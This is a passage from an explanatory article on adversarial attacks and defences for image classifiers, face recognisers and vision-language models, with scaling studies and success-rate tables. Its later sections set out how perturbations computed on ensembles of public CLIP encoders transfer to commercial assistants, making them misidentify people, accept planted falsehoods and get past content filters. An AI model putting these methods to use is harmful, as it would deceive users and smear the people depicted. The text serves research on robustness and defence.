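A 7.6-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 means the network gets more than 12% of pictures wrong instead of about 5%. Robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts in only two kinds of result in the comparison, and by at most 0.4 points.

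These averages mix training methods from several years, and recent networks do better. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The figures for ordinary networks also come from different teams. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists one with 94.8%.

A comparison is more informative when one team trains the same design with and without adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this for three sizes of transformer on ImageNet. The versions trained normally reached 80.4% to 82.7% accuracy, and adversarial training lowered this by about 10 points.

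On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy can now be much smaller. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 with 67.7% robust accuracy and 92.2% clean accuracy, the latter only 2.6 points below the ordinary version's. The robust network trained on 20 million synthetic images, which might have improved the ordinary version too, so 2.6 points probably understates the loss. The smaller loss fits Yang and colleagues' view that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes largely from training methods.

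Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Many recent recipes use a loss called TRADES, which has the form

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \text{Diff}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the unaltered picture, and the second penalises any change in the network's answer under attack. Raising $\beta$ gives more weight to stability.

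Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose adversarial training costs $c$ points of clean accuracy and gives robust accuracy $r$, while the ordinary network fails on every attacked picture. If a share $q$ of pictures are attacks, the robust network makes fewer errors overall when

$$q > \frac{c}{c+r}.$$

For the WideResNet-28-10, that is about 4% of pictures. Bunzel's ImageNet averages, a loss of 8.5 points and a robust accuracy of 46.7%, give about 15%. Few services face attacks on that scale. But the formula counts all errors equally, and a bank may consider one successful impersonation worse than hundreds of honest customers having to try again.

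### Guarantees from random noise

AutoAttack can show that a picture is vulnerable but can't prove that it is safe. Some defences do give a proof, and the best known is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if $p$ is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

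$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud. The shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of copies labelled "cat" can't fall suddenly. It falls fastest if the boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat and the attacker moves the picture directly towards it. With $p$ at 90%, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the guaranteed radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. A change of size 0.3 could lower the "cat" share to 75% at worst, so "cat" would still be the most common label.

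This is a small radius for a photograph. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a change of size 0.64 spread evenly alters each colour value by less than half a brightness level. Changing every value by 4 levels, as in the earlier "dog" example, is nearly ten times the size the guarantee covers.

A larger radius is hard to guarantee because the software can only estimate $p$ by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p$ is only 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8 times $\sigma$, or 1.9 in this example. More noise would increase the radius but make the pictures harder to recognise. Huang and colleagues note that defences with guarantees often classify slowly or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks do.

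A different method avoids sampling by building the network with a small Lipschitz constant, so that its scores can't change quickly as the picture changes. Suppose "cat" leads by 0.6, and a change of size 1 can reduce any lead by at most 1.41. Then no change smaller than $0.6/1.41 \approx 0.42$, or 108/255, can alter the label, and one pass through the network is enough to prove this. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters, includes results for an earlier CIFAR-10 network. That network labeled 71.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 49.0% of pictures its label was both correct and guaranteed at that radius.

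By comparison, the 20 networks in Bunzel's ℓ2 test averaged 76.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a slightly larger budget of 0.5. Some of the gap may come from weaknesses that AutoAttack missed, and some from pictures that are safe but that nobody can prove safe. One small network on RobustBench has almost the same proven and measured robust accuracy at 8/255 (32.2% and 32.6%), but its clean accuracy is only 44.7%.

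These guarantees cover only changes of a stated kind and size. They don't establish that the original label was correct, so a network can provably give the same wrong label under every such change. They also don't cover printed glasses, which change some pixels by far more than the radius allows, or camera movement, which shifts the whole picture.

### Resistance to other kinds of change

Adversarial training has a similar limitation, because developers have to choose which changes to train against. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits resisted changes up to the maximum size used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply when changes were slightly larger.

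Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained only against ℓ∞ changes, testing them under that limit and two others. One of these, the ℓ1 limit, caps the sum of all the changes. A budget of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 black pixels white without changing anything else, which is very different from changing every pixel slightly.

| Network | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
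| ConvNeXt-B, new first layers | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, new first layers | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same ConvNeXt-L, tested on larger pictures | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The resistance carries over partly, and much less to ℓ1 changes than to ℓ2 changes. The new first layers come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). They replaced the layer that cuts the picture into patches with a short series of convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels gradually. Singh, Croce and Hein report that their changes to design and training helped even more against kinds of attack the network had not trained on than against the kind it had trained on.

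Picture size also affects the results. Testing the same ConvNeXt-L on larger pictures raised its ℓ1 score by more than 11 points, probably in part because the budget stayed the same while the number of pixels more than doubled. ViT-g/14 finished its training on pictures of this larger size, so its results are best compared with the row above it. It is still about 13 points ahead of that row on ℓ1 changes.

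These limits all describe small changes to image files, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that use stickers or glasses. In Cohen and Sharif's tests with infrared glasses, adversarial training made one recogniser harder to fool by impersonation but did almost nothing to stop dodging.

### Defending face recognition

Kilany and Mahfouz divide the defences for face verification into those that change how the recogniser is trained and those that process the picture before the recogniser sees it. Adversarial training is the most popular defence of the first kind. It works much as it does for object recognition, except that the attack moves a face's embedding away from the right person or towards a wrong one. The resistance must also extend to people outside the training set, who make up nearly everyone a deployed system will see.

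Kilany and Mahfouz warn that recognisers trained against particular attacks remain vulnerable to others. In Tremoço and colleagues' competition, the winning recogniser similarly resisted gradient-based dodging attacks better than it resisted a plain grid of black lines.

The loss of clean accuracy also matters more for faces than for ImageNet, where a researcher would consider a one-point loss excellent. The best mugshot algorithm in NIST's tests misses 0.2% of true matches. If adversarial training raised that by one percentage point, to 1.2%, the system would turn away six times as many genuine users.

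Processing the picture avoids retraining the recogniser. Some defences try to clean every picture before matching it, while others clean only those that a detector flags as suspicious, which leaves most genuine users' pictures unaltered. Suppose that cleaning makes 2% of genuine faces fail to match and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures. Cleaning every picture would then wrongly reject 2% of genuine users, while cleaning only the flagged ones would wrongly reject 0.02%.

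However, the detector is usually another trained network, so an attacker can design a picture that fools both networks. By 2017, Carlini and David Wagner had bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Cleaning with a diffusion model adds noise to the picture and then reconstructs it. Huang and colleagues report that adaptive attacks get past this defense too, and that it makes classification much slower.

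Operators can also make attacks harder without retraining the model. A stricter match threshold reduced impersonation in Huang et al.'s tests of commercial services, but it makes dodging easier, so it suits a bank better than a police search. Withholding numerical scores hinders attacks like Kim et al.'s, but not attacks that use an image computed on another model.

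## Whether larger models and more data reduce vulnerability

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Developers could avoid both drawbacks if making ordinary networks larger were enough to make them hard to fool. If it isn't, extra parameters and training pictures might still make adversarial training work better. Researchers have tested both possibilities. For ordinary networks, the result depends on whether the attacker designs the altered picture for the network under attack.

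### Ordinary networks and ready-made distortions

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of ordinary networks. It covers 36 published networks with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers altered ImageNet photographs by shifting the colours at random, overlaying semi-transparent circles or polygons, moving the object to a new background, and adding blur, noise or fake weather. They also used an existing collection of paintings, sketches and embroidery of the same kinds of object.

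Their attack success rate is the share of pictures that a network classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it. A network therefore can't score well merely by being accurate on unaltered photographs. Averaged over the six kinds of change, the rate fell as networks and training sets grew:

$$\text{ASR} = -13.39 \log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 141.18, \qquad \text{ASR} = -3.16 \log_{10}(\text{images}) + 55.53$$

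Each tenfold increase in parameters went with a fall of about 13.4 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in training images with a fall of about 3.2 points.

For a network with 25 million parameters, the logarithm is 7.40, and the first formula gives $141.18 - 13.39 \times 7.40$, or about 42%. For one with 1.1 billion parameters, it gives about 20%. The best network in the comparison, Meta's DINOv2-G, is that size, but its measured rate was 10.3%, about half what the formula gives.

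The line must be wrong somewhere, because it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and then goes negative, which a success rate can't do. It therefore doesn't show that a large enough network can't be fooled. The table compares the line with an S-shaped curve that passes through the same values at 25 million and 1.1 billion parameters but never reaches zero.

| Parameters | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
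|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 42% | 42% |
| 300 million | 28% | 27% |
| 1.1 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 35 billion | 0% | 9% |
| 1 trillion | −20% | 4% |

The two are almost impossible to tell apart over most of the range that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, but their predictions beyond it are completely different. The line reaches zero only for a network twelve times larger than the largest in the study. DINOv2-G's result also shows that something other than size can change the rate by ten points, nearly as much as a tenfold increase in parameters does. Even a rate of zero would only mean that these particular distortions no longer worked.

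### Size, quantity and quality

Developers usually train larger networks on more images, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. In this collection, the correlation between them was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, almost all of the benefit went to size:

$$\text{ASR} = -0.46 \log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53 \log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 137.67$$

The effect that seemed to come from data has fallen from 3.16 points to 0.46. The formulas imply that networks trained on ten times as many images also had about 1.6 times as many parameters on average. That extra size accounts for $12.53 \times \log_{10} 1.6$, or roughly 2.6 points of the 2.7-point drop.

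Comparisons that hold one factor fixed are more convincing. Meta trained the four DINOv2 networks on the same 142 million images, and the larger ones did better, so size seems to help even without more data.

More data can also make a network of the same size harder to fool. Attacks on BEiTv2, a network with 86 million parameters, succeeded 25.4% of the time when it was trained only on ImageNet's standard 1.2 million pictures, and 20.1% of the time when it was also trained on a larger ImageNet collection of about 14 million. This is a much bigger effect than the joint formula gives for data, but the improvement was very uneven. The success rate fell from 61% to 24% when the researchers moved objects onto a background of smooth random noise, and stayed almost the same when they changed colours at random.

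The joint formula may assign such a small effect to data partly because the largest collections come from the web and contain many poor pictures. In the researchers' fits, networks trained on web collections were about 7 points higher than others trained on the same number of images. DINOv2's developers selected their training pictures carefully, and two networks from Google's SigLIP family did not quite match DINOv2-G despite training on 155 times as many images.

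The next table compares four versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. All have about 428 million parameters.

| Training collection | Images | Average success of all attacks | Faint circles | Dense circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller | 400 million | 27.1% | 23.2% | 83.0% |
| MetaCLIP, full | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 18.8% | 77.3% |
| DFN | 2 billion | 24.0% | 15.0% | 87.7% |
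| LAION and COYO (EVA02) | 2 billion | 18.5% | 11.6% | 69.8% |

With the MetaCLIP collections, six times as much data lowered the average by 2.8 points. The last two networks differ by 5.5 points even though they used equal amounts of data. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this difference to how the networks' developers chose the pictures, but EVA02's modified design may explain part of it.

Average results can mislead anyone defending such a network, because an attacker can choose the most effective mask. The DFN version is harder to fool on average than the smaller MetaCLIP version but easier to fool with dense circles, which succeed at least 70% of the time against each of the four networks. The researchers suggest that the DFN developers' quality filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects. The same mask also tended to work best across a family of networks, so an attacker might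 choose well without knowing exactly which member a company uses.

Training on a distortion can make up for having a much smaller model and far less data. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained ResNet50, an older network with 26 million parameters, on images with polygon masks. In a ten-class test with a dense mask not used in the retraining, its accuracy rose from 26% to 87%. That matched DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters and trained on over a hundred times as many images. The retrained network handled new shapes and rotations, but did much less well with colours it hadn't trained on.

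### When the attacker adapts to each network

Nobody designed these distortions to fool a particular network. Zimmerli and colleagues call them black-box attacks, but they are weaker than most such attacks because the attacker neither queries the target nor computes anything on a substitute model. The researchers say future work should check whether the same trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

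A later experiment on the same DINOv2 family suggests that they don't. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked three of its networks with full access to their parameters, changing each colour value by at most 3/255. The networks' task was to find other photographs of the same Oxford landmark. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right photographs come first. SIA, the attack in the last column, is designed to still work after the image is resized, rotated or similarly processed.

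| Network | Parameters | Unaltered pictures | After PGD | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 21 million | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| DINOv2-B | 86 million | 88.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2-L | 300 million | 88.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The largest of these networks has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. On the fitted line for ready-made distortions, this gives it an advantage of about 15 points. Against an attack computed for each network, its advantage was at most one point. In a separate test of object classification, the smallest network's accuracy also fell from 94.9% to zero.

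The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose that one in a thousand small random changes to a picture misleads a small network, and only one in a billion misleads a large one (invented numbers). Someone who alters the picture without regard to the network will almost never fool the large one. An attacker with the gradient can use it to search for the misleading changes, so their rarity gives little protection as long as some exist nearby. Training on more varied pictures helps a network cope with variety, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for eliminating every small change that would mislead it.

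CV Dazzle and surgical masks are like the ready-made distortions, because their wearers don't adapt them to a particular recogniser. Scale is therefore plausibly part of why recognisers came to cope with them. Designed glasses and make-up are closer to the attacks in the last table. But none of the scaling studies here tested face recognisers, and the face-paint experiment showed no clear trend with size.

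Larger networks may still be easier to protect. Belousov and colleagues tried a filter that reduces each colour channel to a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. With three levels per channel, the score under SIA rose to 72 for the smallest network and 89 for the largest. On unaltered pictures, the filter lowered the smallest network's score by 7 points and the largest's by only 0.3. The larger network could evidently recognise landmarks in much cruder pictures.

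However, the attacker in the comparison of network sizes didn't know about the filter. Belousov and colleagues tested an attacker who did, but only against the smallest network. In the landmark task, that attacker lowered the network's score from 72 to about 68. Some settings of the attack failed even against the undefended classifier, which suggests that a better attack might do more damage, as has happened with earlier filters.

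### Giving adversarial training more to work with

Scale has a much clearer effect on networks trained against attacks. Wang and colleagues increased the size of the network, the size of the training set and the length of training in separate steps, so the effect of each is visible. The table gives results on ImageNet under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. The three networks have roughly 90, 300 and 630 million parameters, and computation is relative to the first row.

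| Network | Pictures added to ImageNet's 1.3 million | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16, longer training | 13 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14, longer training | 13 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
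| ViT-L/16, longer training | 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14, longer training | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H with only the standard ImageNet pictures more than tripled the computation but added just 0.2 points of robust accuracy. The same move added 2.2 points when the networks also trained on 13 million more pictures. In the two short ViT-L runs, more varied data helped even though the total number of training examples was the same. This is roughly what one would expect if Schmidt and colleagues are right and Bubeck and Sellke are too, since a robust network would then need many examples and enough parameters to fit them smoothly.

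Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so part of the gain in robust accuracy came from better recognition in general. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could spoil 28% of correctly classified pictures in the first row and still 18% in the last row, despite 77 times as much computation.

The largest network that Wang and colleagues trained, ViT-g/14, has a billion parameters. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record, and its training took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record holder's. They estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much if they had not used shrunken images and weaker attacks for most of the training. They saw no sign that the gains were running out.

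### Forecasts from small pictures

Researchers have made more formal forecasts with CIFAR-10, where a single training run is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks with different sizes, losses, numbers of attack steps and amounts of data. They took the best result at each level of computation $C$ and fitted a curve:

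$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01}$$

Under this formula, ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023. A network at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Reaching 70% would take about 5 million times as much computation.

That last figure is very sensitive to rounding, because the published exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce the multiple to about 30,000, and one of 0.005 would raise it to more than 20 trillion. The researchers also fell short when they tried to reproduce a published recipe, reaching 59.9% instead of the original 63.6%. This unexplained gap is bigger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

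Other teams had already passed 70% by 2023. Those records relied on up to 50 million synthetic images, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million. They had found that accuracy improved faster with computation when they added synthetic data. Their formula shows that more computation achieves little with their training method, but a better method can exceed the formula's predictions.

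Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, therefore included the quality of the synthetic images in their formula. They made more than 230 training runs, using networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a number that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. For a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images, the predicted loss is

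$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their runs. The loss combines errors on unaltered and attacked pictures. Its first term shrinks as the network grows, and its second as the training set grows. The third term depends on neither, so the loss can't fall below it.

Under this formula, enlarging only the network soon stops helping. Suppose the first two terms are both 0.10, the floor is 0.48 and $\alpha$ is 0.3 (the terms and the exponent are invented). Doubling the parameters lowers the total from 0.68 to about 0.66. Even an infinitely large network would only lower it to 0.58, because the 0.10 due to limited data would remain.

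In the fit, the best way to use more computation is to increase network size and training data at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much computation, the best network would be about 9 times larger and its training set about 11 times larger. Earlier researchers had made their networks too big. With the same computation as the previous record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, and its robust accuracy was one point higher. They then used more computation and reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, three points above the old record.

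The researchers forecast that even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that people would also get about 90% of the same attacked pictures right, because some no longer clearly show the labelled object. To reach that level, a network would need about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The record network had used a little over $10^{21}$.

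The ceiling is easier to believe than the estimate of $10^{30}$ operations. An attack that turns a horse into something people call a deer should count against the test, so a ceiling below 100% makes sense when attacks may change images this much. But the computation needed to reach a target grows without limit as the target approaches the ceiling, and here the two are so close that a small error in either would change the estimate enormously. For perfect data, the formula above puts the floor at a loss of 0.48, while another formula that the researchers tried puts it at 0.52. That difference is almost as large as the 0.05 by which the loss would still exceed the floor after $10^{25}$ operations. The forecast also assumes billions of times more computation than the largest run used in the fit, and it covers one type of network and one set of tiny photographs.

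### What followed

The 73.7% record still stood in 2026, which fits the forecast that further gains would be expensive, but it could also have lasted because few teams thought tiny photographs were worth the money. Huang and colleagues' diffusion-based recipe showed that better methods could still be found.

Other researchers have reused robust networks as parts of larger systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with Wang and colleagues' networks supplying the vision. The attacker has full access to the model. The study also includes a version given further adversarial training after the vision network was added, so resistance inherited from that network can be compared with resistance learned by the whole system.

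Belousov and colleagues regard adversarial training as too expensive for the large general-purpose networks that companies now build on. They also point out that retraining the vision part of a finished vision-language model can break its connection with the language part, so they looked for a filter that works in front of an unchanged network. Their view is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because adversarial training can be effective even if few developers are willing to pay for it.

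### Attackers can spend more too

All the forecasts above hold the attack fixed while the defender uses more computation. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) let both sides increase their computation. They tested language models, mostly ones that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Their main attack uses gradients to choose a short string of apparent nonsense and adds it to the end of the text.

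Size alone again did not reliably protect models. For film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% against a model with 8 million parameters to below 20% against one with 12 billion. For spam, the rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of resistance, but more computation, because each example took more computation to process. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Each time the defender of a given model doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before. If the attacker needed 1.5 times as much (an invented figure), then after ten doublings the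 defender would be using 1,024 times as much computation as at the start, and the attacker only 58 times as much.

Using a larger model shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently large model with adversarial training might eventually require more resources to attack than to defend, but no model they tested had reached that point. Larger models also learned more general resistance. After training against strings at the end of a text, they resisted strings placed shortly before the end better than small models did, but no model of any size reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

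Later work on language models has not found a simple benefit from size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three models that grade AI answers. Inserting a sentence fooled the larger ones more often, but the middle-sized one was the hardest to fool with most other attacks. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), larger models took up to 20 times as much computation to break, but attacks eventually succeeded about as often at every size.

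Increasing the computation needed for an attack protects a model only if attackers can't get that much computing power. Part of the increase comes from running a larger model, which also takes the defender more computation. Attacks on images need very little computation to begin with. The 50 attack steps that ruined DINOv2-L's results probably take no more than a few seconds per photograph on one modern graphics chip, so even a twentyfold increase would mean waiting only a minute or two.

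## Whether the newest general-purpose AI models are harder to fool

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They can describe a photograph, for example, or read the text in it. In tests during 2026, changing each colour value in an image by at most 3% to 6% of the brightness range fooled every commercial model tested some of the time, and most of them often. These models have far more general knowledge than a classifier with a fixed list of labels, which might help them notice a misleading pattern or reason their way past it, but it did not prevent these errors.

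### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text that software has turned into lists of numbers, so a picture has to be put into the same form. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of vision-language models, also called multimodal large language models (MLLMs). A separate network, the image encoder, turns the picture into visual tokens, and a connecting layer converts these into lists that the language model can process.

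One public encoder, a version of CLIP, divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 squares and produces a token for each, plus one that summarises the whole picture. In this design the language model receives only the tokens, not the pixels. If an altered photograph of a cat produces the tokens of a dog, even a language model that works perfectly will describe a dog.

Companies keep their encoders secret, so the attacker uses several public ones. As in the impersonation attack on face recognisers, the attacker alters an image to bring its embeddings closer to those of a target picture. CLIP gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so the target can also be a phrase.

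The result can transfer to a commercial model because encoders trained on similar material represent it in similar ways. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adjusted random noise to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The noise turned into a rough figure holding a cigarette, with fragments of the words around it. When they asked Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, for a new picture based on this one, it produced a realistic image of Musk smoking. The pattern evidently carried the content of the phrase and didn't depend on a quirk of one encoder.

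Attacks succeed much more often when the patterns are computed on several encoders at once. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, computed patterns on three versions of CLIP together and tested them on 100 pairs of pictures. The attacks succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-5.4, 82% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. With only one version of CLIP, the rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14%.

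Fine detail seems to make a pattern depend on the encoders used to create it. Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore match the pattern to a coarse, blocky version of the target first, then add detail in stages (*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, 2026).

### Misidentified people

Zhang and colleagues' title refers to the credibility an attacker's falsehood gains when an AI model repeats it, because people tend to trust a model's description of a picture. Training the model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because it is already answering honestly and within its rules about a picture that differs from the one the user sees.

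The researchers deliberately used attack methods about ten years old. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on several public CLIP models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested six widely used vision-language models. In their larger tests, on mistaken identity and content filters, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time.

The identity test used photographs of ten celebrities, each altered towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. The models were then asked who was in each picture.

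| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

As with face recognisers, hiding a person's identity was much easier than getting the model to name a chosen person instead. The last column probably overstates the attack's effect a little, because "I don't know" counts as a failure to identify the person, and a model may not recognise every celebrity even in an unaltered photograph. The first column is less likely to be overstated, since a model would almost never name one particular wrong celebrity by accident.

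Even the 22% may understate the danger, because an attacker can try several versions in a private account and post only one that works. Five independent attempts would give about a 71% chance of at least one success, though some pairs of people are harder to confuse than others.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from the table because they refused to name people in photographs. A model that refuses can still misperceive the picture. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude a computer-generated portrait of a woman beside a copy altered with noise towards a man's portrait, and Claude described two different people of different genders. GPT-5.4 and Grok also denied that the two pictures showed the same person. All three correctly identified the tampered picture when asked, because they noticed the noise, but they still didn't connect the altered picture with the original.

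The refusals were also inconsistent. The researchers altered a screenshot of a *New York Times* article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, using a photograph of Musk as the target. Five of the six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude, identified the article's subject as Musk every time, although the text named Ahn. Only Llama correctly identified Ahn.

That attack failed on every model when the researchers altered only the photograph, because the models could still read the article's text. Even when the whole screenshot was altered, a model read the headline correctly when asked what the article said about the person. The wording of a question can therefore determine whether an attack works, which helps an attacker who posts the question along with the picture.

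In another example, an image of a headline about a billionaire's death was altered to look to an AI model like a photograph of Musk. Grok rejected the story when asked who had died, because it found no other report of it. But when asked only who it was, Grok named Musk, which would lead anyone reading the headline to conclude wrongly that he had died.

Letting a model search the web may not correct the mistake, because search engines also depend on image encoders. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

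In one test that included GPT-5.4 and Claude, researchers altered eight photographs of historical events so that models would associate them with the phrase "fake news", then asked the models whether the photographs were authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake 37.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 67.5%, while one Gemini model did so every time. These figures are hard to interpret because the photographs really had been altered, and a model might have called them fake because it detected the noise. Altered pictures also usually got past the content filters that Zhang and colleagues tested.

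### Newer models and a stronger attack

Jia and colleagues' study, from October 2026, covers more recent models and uses a stronger attack. The attack doubles the limit on how much each pixel can change, to 16/255, and computes each pattern using five public encoders. It matches the token that summarises the whole picture, and also sorts the tokens for individual squares into ten groups and pairs these with similar groups in the target. It brightens, darkens and tints the picture at each step so that the pattern doesn't depend on exact colours. In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, the full method succeeded 85.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and tint, and to 69.2% without the grouped squares.

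The main test used 1,000 pairs of pictures. The model under attack described both the altered picture and the target in at most 25 words, and a second model, GPT-4o, scored how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. An attack succeeded if the score was at least 0.5. The table shows the results for five models tested in August 2026, along with two older attacks.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
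|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

These are the newest models tested in the studies described here. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. If those models use encoders that represent pictures much as CLIP does, the same kind of attack should work on them to some extent, but its success rates could be quite different.

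Filtering the picture before the model processed it gave only partial protection. Jia and colleagues tested six filters with the slightly older models. Saving the picture as a compressed JPEG lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The best filter, a trained network that tries to remove the pattern, lowered it to 58.7%. The attacks in these tests weren't designed to get around the filters, so one that was would probably succeed more often.

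### Comparing one generation with the next

Success rates from different studies are weak evidence of whether models are improving. Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 44.5% of the time against GPT-5.4, while Jia and colleagues' succeeded 67.2% of the time against the same model. Each row below therefore compares models under the same attack and scoring method. Each study tested its own attack, and both also tested M-Attack-V2. The GPT-5.6 figures are averages over its three versions.

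| Older and newer model | Study | Study's own attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4 | Yuan and colleagues | 46.9%, then 44.5% | 41.2%, then 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then 3 Flash | Yuan and colleagues | 67.4%, then 50.8% | 65.9%, then 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5 | Jia and colleagues | 67.2%, then 69.6% | 38.3%, then 45.4% |
| GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 | Jia and colleagues | 69.6%, then 58.9% | 45.4%, then 28.8% |
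| Claude Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues | 82.2%, then 75.6% | 72.3%, then 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, then 3.7 Flash | Jia and colleagues | 77.6%, then 81.2% | 52.5%, then 55.3% |

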